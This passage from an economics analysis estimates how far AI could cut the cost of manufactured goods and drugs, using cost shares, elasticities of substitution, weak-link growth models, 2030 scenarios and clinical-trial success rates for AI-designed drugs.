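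R&D is an imperfect stand-in for knowledge work. It includes prototypes, laboratory supplies and clinical trials, which AI may not make much cheaper. It leaves out legal work and much of the routine engineering that keeps a factory running. The survey also covers only companies that do or pay for R&D, so the average for a whole industry may be lower.

A count of engineers gives a rough check for cars. US vehicle and parts makers employed 96,449 mechanical engineers in 2024, according to Data USA's *Motor vehicles & motor vehicle equipment manufacturing*. If each costs $150,000 a year, the total is about $14.5 billion, or 1.5 percent of the industry's 2022 sales. Adding that full amount to the R&D figure would raise the share only from 3.5 to 5 percent, and many of these engineers are already included in it.

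Purchased services are harder to estimate because the best breakdown is old. The US International Trade Commission's *Services' Contribution to Manufacturing* found that services made up 25.3 percent of what American manufacturers bought from other firms in 2011, and 47.6 percent for makers of computers and electronics. Nearly half of the services that manufacturers bought in 2008 were business services. Together these figures suggest that business services were about 12 percent of purchases, or about 7 percent of a manufacturer's costs if purchases are 60 percent of those costs. But the Commission's definition of business services includes banking, insurance, telecommunications and equipment leasing, so law and engineering are only part of the 7 percent.

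Counts of office staff have the same problem. USITC found that business-service jobs made up 32.5 percent of US manufacturing employment in 2012, up from 29.7 percent in 2002. This group includes in-house lawyers and engineers, but also managers, salespeople and clerks.

The 8 percent in the illustration is a reasonable guess for cars and machinery, though it may be somewhat high. It is too low for chips and medicines and probably too high for basic chemicals.

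### Why the service share of exports is too high

Some published figures seem to imply much larger savings. In *Services In Global Value Chains*, a report for the OECD, Miroudot and Cadestin (2017) found that services account for about 37 percent of the value of manufacturing exports, or 53 percent including the service work that manufacturers do in-house. Halving the cost of all these services would make exported goods about 26 percent cheaper.

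Engineering, design and legal work make up less than half of that 53 percent. The in-house functions that Miroudot and Cadestin list employ between 25 and 60 percent of manufacturing workers, depending on the country, and include transport, logistics, distribution, sales and after-sales repair. An AI system that writes contracts does not replace the lorry drivers and warehouse workers who provide some of these services.

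The 37 percent already includes services that suppliers bought further up the chain, so applying the supply-chain multiplier to it would count those services twice. The multiplier applies to a firm's own share, such as the 8 percent in the illustration.

Newer figures are similar. Wu, Bokor and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring servicification and impacts of services trade and policy*, a report for the UN's trade and development body, put services at 30 to 35 percent of value added in industry, based on the latest OECD estimates. They warn that input-output tables record only sales between firms, so a car maker's own design office counts as manufacturing. Surveys of firms in Asia and the Pacific suggest that service tasks can reach half of production costs, close to the OECD's 53 percent, but neither figure separates professional services such as legal work from other services such as road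 transport.

### One formula, two forecasts

In 2024 Daron Acemoglu used Hulten's theorem to forecast that AI would raise total factor productivity by 0.66 percent over ten years. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel separately used the same theorem that year and forecast 6.8 percent. MIT Stone Center's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI on Productivity* lists the numbers multiplied together to produce each forecast.

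| | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP from tasks AI can affect | 20% | 60% |
| Share of those tasks that firms can profitably automate | 23% | 50% |
| Average cost saving | 27% | 40% |
| Labour's share of value added, adjusted for exposure to AI | 53.5% | 57% |
| TFP gain over ten years | 0.66% | 6.8% |

Aghion and Bunel chose a higher number than Acemoglu on every line. They differ most on how much of the economy AI can affect, but changing that line alone would raise Acemoglu's forecast only to 2 percent. The rest of the gap comes from several smaller differences multiplied together.

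Acemoglu's estimates of what AI can affect and how much it saves now look too low, because they reflect the tools available by 2024. The share of tasks that firms can profitably automate is harder to judge, because it depends on the cost of changing how a firm works as well as what the software can do.

The pump and car examples assumed that firms use AI for all of their knowledge work. If firms use it for only half of that work, and it halves the cost of that half, the direct saving on an 8 percent share falls from 4 percent to 2 percent, and the supply-chain total falls from 8 percent to 4 percent. Legal fees have risen so far, which suggests that even these smaller savings may take a while to reach buyers.

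Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, use a similar formula for the years to 2030. In their middle scenario, labour receives 60 percent of income, AI affects 30 percent of tasks, firms use it for 40 percent of the work on those tasks, and each use lowers the cost by 0.45 log points, or about 36 percent:

*0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.032*

TFP therefore rises by about 3 percent. The modest scenario gives 0.7 percent and the extreme one 13.4 percent. All three scenarios cover only office and professional work and leave out rapid progress in robots, so they are of little use for estimating what cheaper manual labour could do.

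A TFP gain also need not lower prices in dollars. It makes goods cheaper relative to people's incomes, which include both wages and returns on capital. In the middle scenario, wages would be about 5.5 percent higher than without AI if firms could easily get all the machines and buildings they wanted. But capital is slow to expand, so its owners take much of the gain and wages are only 1.9 percent higher. For a household that lives on wages, goods become more affordable by only that 1.9 percent.

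### What the rule leaves out

A service's share of total cost is a good guide to the savings from a small price cut but not from a very large one, because the share changes as the price falls. If drawings make up 8 percent of a manufacturer's costs and it keeps using the same number, halving their price saves 4 percent of the original total cost, a second halving saves 2 percent and a third saves 1 percent. *The Macroeconomic Cost of Network Impedance (2026)* estimated an average elasticity of substitution between inputs of about 0.49 across 174 US industries, which suggests that most manufacturers would use somewhat more of a service as it got cheaper, but its share of their costs would still shrink.

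The engineering share also leaves out the value of finishing sooner. Suppose a chemical plant costs $100 million, including $10 million for engineering. Halving the engineering bill saves $5 million. If better planning also finishes the plant a year sooner, and the owner has borrowed an average of $50 million at 8 percent, the owner saves another $4 million in interest and can start selling a year earlier. The accounting rule would record the lower interest cost afterwards, but nobody could have predicted it from the engineering bill.

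The rule compares the price of the same product before and after a change, so it can miss the benefits of new or improved products. If a better design makes a pump last 20 years instead of 10 at the same price, the yearly cost of owning one roughly halves, but the measured price stays the same unless statisticians adjust for quality. A drug for a disease that had no treatment has no earlier price to compare with.

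These gains could be much larger than the savings on fees, but they may arrive slowly. Korinek and colleagues model research separately and find that faster discovery adds well under 1 percent to labour productivity by 2030, even in their extreme scenario. In that scenario, the stock of useful ideas is only 0.6 percent larger in 2030 than it would have been without AI, although the extra research would eventually make it about 10 percent larger. The effect is small partly because ideas take years to accumulate and partly because research still depends on physical work such as running experiments. They consider these figures a likely lower bound, because their model leaves out some of the ways research and automation speed each other up.

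## Why the inputs that stay expensive limit the gain

Halving the price of engineering, design and legal work takes a few percent off the cost of making a pump. If AI makes some of this work almost free, as it may, the saving depends on whether the maker can use more of it in place of metal, labour and energy.

### When one input becomes free

Suppose one input has a cost share of *s*, its price falls to a fraction *p* of the old price, and all other prices stay the same. Economists usually assume that the elasticity of substitution, written σ, has the same value at every price. The product then costs this fraction of what it used to:

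*[s × p^(1−σ) + (1 − s)]^(1/(1−σ))*

If the input becomes free, *p* is zero. As long as σ is below 1, the first term vanishes, which leaves:

*(1 − s)^(1/(1−σ))*

The table gives the fall in a product's cost when the input starts at 10 percent of it.

| New price of the input | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the old price | 5.0% | 5.8% | 6.5% |
| A tenth | 9.0% | 13.2% | 18.8% |
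| A hundredth | 9.9% | 17.2% | 31.3% |
| Free | 10% | 19% | 65% |

σ makes little difference if the input's price only halves, but if the input becomes free, the product becomes 10 percent or 65 percent cheaper, depending on σ. People who agree that AI will make engineering almost free can therefore still disagree widely about what a pump will cost. The 65 percent figure is an extreme case. At σ = 0.9, cutting the input's price to a hundredth of its old level saves less than half as much as making it free.

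At σ = 0, the maker uses the same amount of everything else as before and saves only what it used to pay for the drawings. At σ = 0.5, it also uses 10 percent less of everything else, for example because careful design replaces some of the metal. At σ = 0.9, it would need 61 percent less iron, labour and electricity for each pump, which is hard to imagine however good the drawings are. At σ = 1 or above, free drawings would make the pump free.

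If knowledge services, 6 percent of the pump's cost, became free, the maker would save $600 at σ = 0 and $1,164 at σ = 0.5. The extra $564 comes from using less of the other inputs, which a better design makes possible. A breakthrough could save more, because the formula assumes the maker chooses among methods it already knows.

### Estimates of the elasticity

Published estimates of σ cover broad categories, such as machines and workers, rather than drawings and castings. *Past Automation and Future A.I* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses a value of 0.3, starting from studies of how readily firms replace labour with capital (machines, buildings and software). One review of those studies put the average at 0.3, and more recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. These figures include cases where a firm hands a task from a worker to a machine, so the elasticity Jones and Tonetti need, between different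 tasks such as designing a casing and casting it, should be lower.

Korinek and colleagues use 0.5, which comes from a study of three broad groups of occupations, but they note that some estimates are above 1. Their figure is close to the average of about 0.49 across US industries mentioned earlier. Using 0.3 instead of 0.5 changes the results a great deal when AI makes a large share of work free.

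If σ is below 1, an input's share of spending should shrink as it gets cheaper. Computers test this over a much larger price fall than most studies cover. In the talk *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) pointed out that a phone now has about 100 million times as many transistors as a computer of the early 1970s. Yet according to Jones and Tonetti, the share of US private-business income that goes to computers rose only from about 3.7 percent to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0 percent.

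The fall in the share since 2000 is good evidence that computing power has not replaced most other inputs. But the share rose in the late 1990s, when businesses were finding new uses for computers, so σ may not be constant. Most of the figures also predate the boom in AI data centres.

Bontadini, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Is Software Eating the World?*, propose using the income share of AI software and equipment in the same way. By their formula, if the price of AI capital halves relative to wages, the income of AI capital falls by 29 percent relative to labour's when σ is 0.5 and rises by 41 percent when σ is 1.5. They warn that early estimates of σ can be too low, because firms have to redesign jobs, procedures and supplier relationships before they can use AI fully. Their own results fit both a weak-link economy and one in which firms have not yet reorganised enough, so a low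 σ today could be partly temporary.

### Jones and Tonetti's weak-link model

Jones and Tonetti model output as the result of many tasks, all of them necessary. Either people or machines can do each task, and a firm uses whichever is cheaper. Automation means switching a task from people to machines.

Switching a task from a person to a machine saves almost nothing at first, and the gain comes later as the machine improves faster. If welding a pump's frame costs $32 by hand and $40 by machine, the firm waits to switch until the machine's cost has fallen to $32, when both methods cost the same. If machines improve 3.6 percent a year faster than people, ten years later the machine does the job for about 30 percent less than a person would. Growth comes from moving more tasks to the machines that improve quickly.

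To measure past automation, Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list at least 100 essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one by decade. By this count, machines did about a third of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81 percent in 2023. In an average year they took over 1.7 percent of the tasks that people still did. Jones and Tonetti also assume that firms tend to automate the tasks with the highest labour costs first.

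Combined with official productivity data, these estimates imply that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. If firms had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they already had, the economy would have lost 87 percent of its TFP growth up to 2023. If the car industry had done the same in 1987, it would have lost 57 percent of its TFP growth over the next 30 years. Improving machines at tasks they already do raises productivity much less than also automating new tasks, because the tasks that people still do limit total output.

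The measurement depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimate of the rate of automation. If the true rate was only half that estimate, the advantage of machines over people in the economy as a whole falls from 3.6 points a year to 0.1. In the car industry it is still 1.4 points, so the evidence from factories is more robust than the national figure.

**Infinite software.** Jones uses software to show how weak links limit the gains from a single technology. Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, and Jones says that an infinite amount of it would make the country only about 2 percent richer. The figure comes from a formula in the paper with Tonetti, which multiplies GDP by:

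*(1/(1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))*

With *s* at 2 percent, GDP rises by 0.9 percent if σ is 0.3, Jones and Tonetti's preferred value, by 2 percent if σ is 0.5, and by 6 percent if σ is 0.75.

The exponent is smaller than the pump maker's because this formula holds the amount of every other input fixed. The pump maker can spend the $600 it no longer pays for drawings on more metal and labour, but the GDP calculation assumes that the programmers AI replaces do no other work. If they moved to equally productive work, along with the computers and offices they used, the gain at σ = 0.5 would be about 4 percent. The example also leaves out new products and any benefit of software to research. It is a good guide to what free software would add to today's economy, but not an upper limit on what software could eventually do.

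Jones and Tonetti apply the same formula to all work that could be done remotely on a computer, which they take to be a third of GDP. Making all of it free raises GDP by about 19 percent at σ = 0.3 and by 50 percent at σ = 0.5. *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026), a Conversable Economist blog post about Jones's latest journal article, also gives a 19 percent gain, but for AI replacing half of all inputs. That matches the formula at σ = 0.2. At σ = 0.5, replacing half of all inputs would double GDP.

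**Projections.** To project the long run, Jones and Tonetti add research to the model. Research improves machines, better machines take over more tasks, and the extra output pays for more research. They then simulate two futures.

In one scenario, automation continues as it has since 1950. Growth rises only from 2 percent a year to 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than if growth had stayed constant. In the other scenario, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, where they improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people. Growth starts at 4.2 percent, passes 6 percent by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks.

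These figures come from the March 2026 version of the paper and are still changing. In Jones's May slides, growth in the fast case reaches 13 percent instead. The infinite income shows that the model leaves out limits such as land and energy, and it is not a forecast. The late takeoff is the more useful result. Although machines already do most tasks in the model, growth stays moderate for decades because output depends on the tasks that people still do.

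If people always have to do some tasks, growth eventually slows to the rate at which people get better at them. Suppose machines did 95 percent of tasks at no cost and people did the other 5 percent. Output would be about 3.6 times as high if σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, were 0.3, and 20 times as high if it were 0.5. In a factory, the tasks left to people might be clearing a jammed machine or rewiring an old building.

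### Whether AI removes the weak links

Coey (2026) argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* that Jones and Tonetti's model has little that is specific to AI. Coey was responding to the January version, in which Jones and Tonetti projected that output would be only 4 percent higher by 2040 than without the acceleration.

One of Coey's objections is that the model assumes a new idea improves machines at every task by the same proportion. In practice, research effort tends to go to the tasks that hold up production, because improving them pays best. If castings become the most expensive part of a pump, the maker has a strong reason to look for a plastic casing or a faster foundry. This objection matters a great deal for the physical sectors because AI could help with that search, but the incentive to find a substitute does not guarantee that a good one exists.

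Coey also doubts that data from the past 40 years or more apply to research done with AI. AI may help scientists find and combine earlier results more easily and choose better experiments. The model does not separate progress in AI from other progress, so it cannot represent AI systems that improve AI. Jones and Tonetti's fast case partly addresses this by assuming much faster progress everywhere, but it does not explain the cause.

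Coey also suggests adding "digital workers", whose number grows with investment in AI. They would relieve the shortage of labour in software or contract drafting, but could not pour iron without robots. AI can also help people with physical tasks without replacing them, which the model does not allow for. If a technician with an AI diagnostic tool can repair five air conditioners a day instead of four, the wage cost of each repair falls by 20 percent. Coey concedes that proposing such changes is much easier than building a model that includes them.

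Jones and Tonetti extrapolate from a century-long trend in which firms automate tasks one at a time and the hard ones take decades. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) argues that general-purpose AI breaks this trend, because a system that learns one task gets better at others. Robots with similar abilities would then take over the remaining manual tasks, and σ between human and machine work would no longer matter. The post forecasts that robots will match a typical person at general labour by about 2030, and that growth will reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040.

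The post's argument is compatible with Jones and Tonetti's model, in which growth also explodes once machines can do everything. Jones agrees that growth could accelerate, but only after automation has removed the vast majority of weak links. The post and Jones differ on when that will happen. The post's main evidence is that AI can complete increasingly long tasks, as measured by the research group METR, but its claim that this pattern will carry over to physical work is a prediction. It gives examples of dexterous robots, but a demonstration does not show that a robot is cheap and reliable enough for a foundry.

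If human labour stopped being a weak link, others would remain. The post's own forecast is that limits after 2030 will come from things like energy. The elasticity would still matter then, but it would be the elasticity between electricity or copper and everything else.

### The Baumol effect and workers who change jobs

Jones and Tonetti's 19 percent figure doesn't account for what displaced office workers do next. Suppose an economy has 100 workers. Fifty make one design each, and the other 50 make one casting each. Every pump needs one design and one casting, so the economy makes 50 pumps. AI then lets each designer make two designs.

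If nobody changes jobs, the economy makes 100 designs and 50 castings, which is still only enough for 50 pumps. If 17 designers move to the foundry, the other 33 make 66 designs, the foundry makes 67 castings, and the economy makes 66 pumps. Output rises by nearly a third, although foundry workers are no more productive than before, because the 17 workers now make scarce castings instead of surplus designs.

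This is also an example of the Baumol effect. The foundry now employs two-thirds of the workers instead of half, and a casting is worth twice as many designs as before. If AI doubles designers' output again, the best split is 20 designers and 80 foundry workers, and output rises 21 percent, to 80 pumps. After a third doubling, output rises only 10 percent, to 88 pumps. Each improvement in design adds less because fewer people work in design, and output cannot exceed 100 pumps unless the foundry improves.

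Movement between jobs also matters a lot in Jones and Tonetti's model. If the displaced third of the economy moved into the remaining human jobs and worked as productively as the people already there, making all computer-based work free would raise GDP by about 48 percent at σ = 0.3, rather than 19 percent. That is an upper estimate for a fixed stock of machines, since a lawyer would need time to become a competent electrician.

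Filippucci, Gal and Schief collected studies of time savings for a growth model that covers 65 industries. In the model, AI adds up to 0.9 percentage points a year to TFP growth, and knowledge-intensive services gain the most. If AI added the full 0.9 points every year for ten years, TFP would end up about 9 percent higher. The Baumol effect takes away little of the gain if demand is elastic or if workers and capital can move between industries.

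In the pump economy, either mobile workers or elastic demand is enough to avoid most of the loss. If workers can move, they go where output is short. If demand is elastic, people buy many more designs, perhaps as games or custom furniture plans, so the extra designs are useful and workers don't need to move. But elastic demand raises total output without making castings cheaper. A country could get, in extra services, most of the gain that Filippucci, Gal and Schief describe, while households paid much the same for pumps, freight and power.

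### Three scenarios for 2030

Korinek and colleagues include job changes and new investment in the scenarios they published in September 2026 through the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. They assign no probabilities to them. All figures in the table except the growth rate are relative to an economy without AI.

| In 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all work instances done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
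| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Stock of capital | +2.3% | +13.8% | +56.3% |
| Wages in office and professional jobs | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in all other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |

The extreme scenario produces a larger gain than Jones and Tonetti's 19 percent, even though AI does only about half of office and professional work and still costs something. Jones co-wrote both papers. The gains differ because Korinek and colleagues use σ = 0.5 instead of 0.3, let displaced workers look for other jobs, and let the stock of capital grow.

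Growth in capital accounts for much of the increase in GDP, since total factor productivity rises by only about 3 percent in the middle scenario. In the extreme scenario, the country needs 56 percent more capital by 2030 than it would have without AI. Korinek and colleagues assume more investment than five years of saving at historical rates could fund. They argue that much of the new capital would be computing equipment, which investors around the world can finance and builders can install within a year or two.

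That assumption matters for the physical sectors because someone has to make the chips, transformers and buildings. In the model, the price of capital rises with demand, but the model does not separate computing equipment from other capital or represent individual shortages. If transformer makers cannot expand in time, the investment and the GDP gain will come later. Rapid progress in robots, which the scenarios leave out, could relieve some of those shortages.

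Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider growth above 10 percent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and suggest 4 to 5 percent as a more reasonable baseline. Even that would be a large change, since an economy growing at 4.7 percent doubles in 15 years. At 16.6 percent, it would be ten times as large. They argue that double-digit growth requires five things to happen together:

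1. AI automates work quickly and throughout the economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on whatever AI automates, rather than on things that still need human workers or scarce materials.
3. Customers can buy the extra output, and firms invest enough to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyberattacks do not destroy much of the value.
5. AI automates research and makes technology improve explosively.

The second condition is another form of the Baumol effect. If AI makes contracts nearly free, households may spend the savings on housing and repairs, and growth will then depend on how quickly builders and repairers become more productive.

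The fifth condition seems too strict for a short burst of growth. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, GDP grows by 15.4 percent in a year even though faster research has added almost nothing by then. That rate is harder to sustain because the economy eventually runs out of office work to automate. Moll and Imas have bet that growth in US GDP per person will stay below 15 percent in every year through 2033.

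### Whether manual work becomes dearer

Weak links can raise a product's price, not just limit its fall, if AI increases demand for physical work. Alex Danco of a16z gives the example of technicians who install heating and cooling systems. If they can earn $150 an hour at data centres, they will not repair a home air conditioner for less. Apprentices who would have become plumbers may train to work on cooling systems instead, which makes plumbing more expensive too. Households can then pay more for repairs that have nothing to do with AI and are no better than before.

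Danco adds that the same thing can happen within one job. If AI does 99 percent of the work but the law requires a person to approve the result, that person can charge a great deal for the last 1 percent. Danco expects governments to adopt such rules to protect jobs. For a pumping station, the person whose approval is required could be the licensed engineer who seals the drawings or the electrician who certifies the wiring.

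Manual wages rise in all three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues' model, even though some office workers displaced by AI become technicians and compete for the work. A larger economy needs more building, repair and transport, and displaced workers are slow to fill the new jobs. In US data, only 10 percent of unemployed managers and professionals who find work take a job outside office and professional occupations, compared with 28 percent of sales and office workers.

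For the pump maker, factory wages of $1,600 would rise by about $94 in the substantial scenario, less than the $300 it saves by halving its engineering and legal bill. In the extreme scenario, wages would rise by about $538, which exceeds the saving even before counting higher wages at the foundry and the trucking company. Because these increases are relative to the general price level, the pump in the extreme scenario would become more expensive compared with other goods. The calculation assumes that factory workers produce no more per hour than before.

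The reply could still prove right if AI displaces many people without raising output much. In the model, firms' demand for manual workers rises in proportion to output and falls by σ percent for each 1 percent rise in manual wages. Suppose σ is 0.5, output per worker rises by 8 percent and 5 percent more people take manual jobs. Manual wages then rise by about 6 percent. If the same number of people move but output per worker does not rise, manual wages must fall by about 10 percent for firms to hire the extra workers, and the pump maker's wage bill falls by $160.

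## Drugs and materials: faster design and the time taken by tests

A new material or drug, like a better pump design, can be worth far more than the research cost. AI might find an alloy that resists corrosion and doubles the life of an impeller, or a drug for a disease that has no good treatment. But someone has to make the alloy or drug and show that it works, which often takes longer than finding it.

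### From a target to an approved drug

Developing a drug takes 12 to 15 years on average, according to Wellcome's *Unlocking the potential of AI in drug discovery* (2023). Researchers start by choosing a target, usually a protein that helps cause the disease. AI can search genetic and protein data from patients' tissue for likely targets. The drug company Insilico Medicine used it to pick TNIK, an enzyme involved in lung scarring.

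Chemists then need a molecule that acts on the target, reaches the right part of the body and does no serious harm. AI proposes molecules and predicts their properties, so chemists have to make and test fewer of them. Insilico took about 18 months to get from its target to a molecule ready for formal safety tests, as its researchers reported in *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models*. This usually takes four to five years, according to *Artificial intelligence in drug discovery*.

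Such comparisons can overstate AI's contribution. *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a review of cancer drug design, describes an earlier case in which a model designed molecules to block an enzyme called DDR1. Critics pointed out that the widely quoted timeline left out the time spent developing the model, and that the model relied on what chemists already knew about molecules that bind DDR1.

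The next job is to make the molecule. Software can work backwards from a molecule to the reactions that would produce it, but *AI‐Driven Synthesis in Medicinal Chemistry* reports that it gets only about 70 to 75 percent of single steps right. Errors compound over a long recipe, so if each of five steps has a 75 percent chance of working, and the errors are independent, the whole recipe works only 24 percent of the time. Success rates improve a great deal when chemists check the software's suggestions.

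After safety tests in cells and usually in animals, the drug goes into human trials. The table gives typical figures from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US drug regulator, collected in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* (2026).

| Trial phase | Main purpose | People | Length | Share of drugs that move on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | Safety and dose | 20 to 100 | Several months | About 70% |
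| II | Signs that the drug works | Up to several hundred | Several months to 2 years | About 33% |
| III | Proof that it works, and safety in a larger group | 300 to 3,000 | 1 to 4 years | 25% to 30% |

The gaps between trials add a lot of time. For cancer drugs, the three trial phases together take an average of 10.8 years and cost $670.8 million, including failed drugs and the cost of capital, according to *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*.

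AI can shorten some of the work around a trial, particularly the paperwork. *Faster but Not Truer, Part 2* lists company reports that Merck cut the time for a reviewed first draft of a trial report from 180 hours to 80, and that Takeda and the software company Weave Bio cut the work on one application to start human trials from about 100 hours to 3.7. Nobody has independently replicated these results, and the Takeda comparison had a sample of two.

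Even eliminating the time spent on trial reports would shorten drug development only slightly. A report usually takes 83 days from when the company locks the trial's data to final approval. If AI removed this delay after each of the three phases, a twelve-year programme would finish about eight months, or 6 percent, sooner.

### Why better predictions can matter more than speed

Suppose a drug programme takes twelve years, four of them for early research. If AI cuts those four years to one, the programme takes nine years, 25 percent less. Patients get the drug three years sooner, and at an interest rate of 8 percent, the company's future profits are worth 26 percent more today. But the trials cost as much as before, and just as many drugs fail.

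Suppose each candidate costs $100 million to take through trials and has a 10 percent chance of approval. A company then spends an average of $1 billion on trials for each approved drug. If AI finds candidates with a 20 percent chance, that average falls to $500 million, even if the trials take just as long.

That example assumes that every candidate costs the same. A drug that fails early costs much less, so the savings from AI depend on which failures it prevents. *Progress of AI-Driven Drug–Target Interaction Prediction and Lead Optimization* gives industry pass rates of 52 percent in phase I, 28.9 percent in phase II and 8.1 percent overall, which implies about 54 percent for phase III and the regulator's review combined. The next table combines these rates with invented costs of $10 million for phase I, $40 million for phase II and $200 million for phase III.

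| Pass rates | Chance of approval | Trial spending per approved drug |
|---|---|---|
| Industry average | 8.1% | $751 million |
| Phase I rises to 87% | 13.6% | $702 million |
| Phase II rises to 40% | 11.2% | $646 million |
| Both | 18.8% | $610 million |
| Phase II doubles to 57.8% | 16.2% | $561 million |

A much better pass rate in phase I cuts spending per approved drug by only 7 percent, because most of the extra drugs that pass then fail in phase II. Doubling the phase II pass rate doubles the chance of approval but cuts spending by only 25 percent rather than 50, because twice as many drugs enter the expensive phase III trials. Phase III accounts for about $370 million per approved drug in every row, and only cheaper phase III trials or fewer phase III failures can reduce that.

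Better predictions of which molecules will work in patients also help more than a larger number of candidates. Suppose 1 in 100 molecules would work, and a laboratory test passes 90 percent of those and 20 percent of the rest. Of 10,000 molecules, 90 good ones and 1,980 bad ones pass, so about 4 percent of those that pass would work. If AI supplies 100,000 molecules, the share is still 4 percent. If a better test passes the same share of good molecules but only 5 percent of the bad ones, the share that would work rises to about 15 percent.

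In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) used this kind of reasoning to explain why the cost of research and development per new drug rose almost 100-fold after inflation between 1950 and 2010, even though laboratory techniques improved enormously. They calculated that a small improvement in how well a test predicts results in patients, such as an increase of 0.1 in the correlation, can be worth as much as testing 10 or even 100 times as many molecules. Costs may therefore have risen because some tests became worse guides to what happens in people, even as companies ran them much faster.

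*The Power of the Gatekeeper* (Pearlman, 2026) applies the same objection to AI, arguing that cheap drug ideas do not help much if they all have to wait for the same slow trials. Pearlman draws on the investor Bruce Booth, who is otherwise optimistic about AI in biology but expects a glut of candidates to make the industry's research less productive in the near term.

Cheaper development lowers drug prices mainly by making more drugs worth developing, some of which compete with each other. It does not automatically make an approved drug cheaper, because by then the company has already spent the research money, and while the patent lasts it can charge what insurers and health services will pay.

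### Trial results for AI-designed drugs

No drug that AI discovered or designed had full FDA approval as of October 2026, according to AIAIAI.FYI. Insilico's *rentosertib*, which targets TNIK, is the first drug to reach phase III with both a target and a molecule that came from AI. It is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and is often fatal.

McTiernan (2026), in *Insilico's AI Drug Rentosertib Enters Phase III IPF Trial*, reports the main results of the previous trial, a small phase IIa study of 71 patients in China. After 12 weeks, patients on the highest dose could on average breathe out 98.4 millilitres more air than at the start, while those on a placebo could breathe out 20.3 millilitres less. Doctors consider a change of about 80 millilitres enough to matter to a patient, according to *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop*.

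This is encouraging but weak evidence. The trial mainly tested safety, and it divided the patients equally among three doses and a placebo, so each group had only about 18 people. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline* reports that side effects were rare but included liver damage. Good early results in this disease are also not unique to AI-designed drugs. GRI-0621, a form of the old skin drug tazarotene, beat a placebo by 99 millilitres in a phase IIa trial, HCPLive (2026) reported.

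Insilico Medicine (2026) announced in September that the first patient had taken rentosertib in the phase III trial. The trial will compare the drug with a placebo in 320 patients at 47 Chinese hospitals and clinics over 52 weeks, and its main measure is how fast lung capacity declines. Rentosertib entered phase I in 2021, so human testing would take at least six years even if every phase III patient had started treatment on the first day. AI may have saved about three years before the trials began, but the trials take as long as usual.

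*ALOFT-IPF* (Johnson, 2026) reported in October that Bristol Myers Squibb had tested a rival drug, admilparant, in a larger trial of about 1,255 patients over 52 weeks. The lower dose slowed the loss of lung capacity by a statistically significant amount, but the higher dose did not. It would have been hard to learn that from a trial with 18 patients per group.

Zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda, is closer to approval. According to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026), the drug's phase III programme included nearly 3,000 patients. In a direct comparison, it completely cleared the skin of 35 percent of patients after 16 weeks, against 14 percent for Sotyktu, an existing pill that blocks the same protein. The FDA should decide by mid-March 2027.

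People disagree about how much credit AI deserves for zasocitinib. Nimbus, which discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations of molecules, and Sotyktu had already shown that blocking this protein helps patients. The result is good evidence that computers can help chemists design a better molecule for a known target, but not that AI can find the right target. If regulators approve zasocitinib, doctors will have two competing pills, which could lower prices and improve treatment.

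Other AI-designed drugs have failed. Sumitomo and the AI company Exscientia dropped DSP-1181, a drug for obsessive-compulsive disorder, after phase I even though it seemed safe, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery*. Verge Genomics used AI to find a drug for the nerve disease ALS, but the drug did not get past an early trial, according to *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026). Schrödinger, which designs drugs by simulation, stopped a trial of SGR-2921 in August 2025 after the treatment killed two patients, according to IntuitionLabs.

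### Success rates by phase

In the most widely cited count, Jayatunga and colleagues at the Boston Consulting Group tracked 75 drugs that AI-focused companies had put into trials since 2015. *The Omics‐Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost‐Effective Precision Medicine* reports that 21 of the 24 drugs with phase I results succeeded, or 87 percent. In phase II, 4 of 10 succeeded.

The phase I rate is probably better than average, but how much better depends on which average is used. With 24 drugs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 69 to 96 percent. That range is well above the industry average of 52 percent used in the cost example, but it just includes the FDA's figure of about 70 percent.

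BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise* reports that the data company PitchBook viewed the phase II results favourably, comparing the 40 percent success rate with an industry average of 29 percent. Ten drugs are too few to establish an advantage, because if each had a 29 percent chance, four or more would succeed about a third of the time. Other sources put the industry's phase II rate near 40 percent, which would leave no advantage.

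AI may help more in phase I because that phase mostly tests whether the molecule is safe and how the body absorbs and removes it. AI can learn these properties from data on many thousands of earlier molecules. Phase II also tests whether acting on the drug's target helps people with the disease. AI has far fewer examples of this to learn from, because few targets have ever reached that stage.

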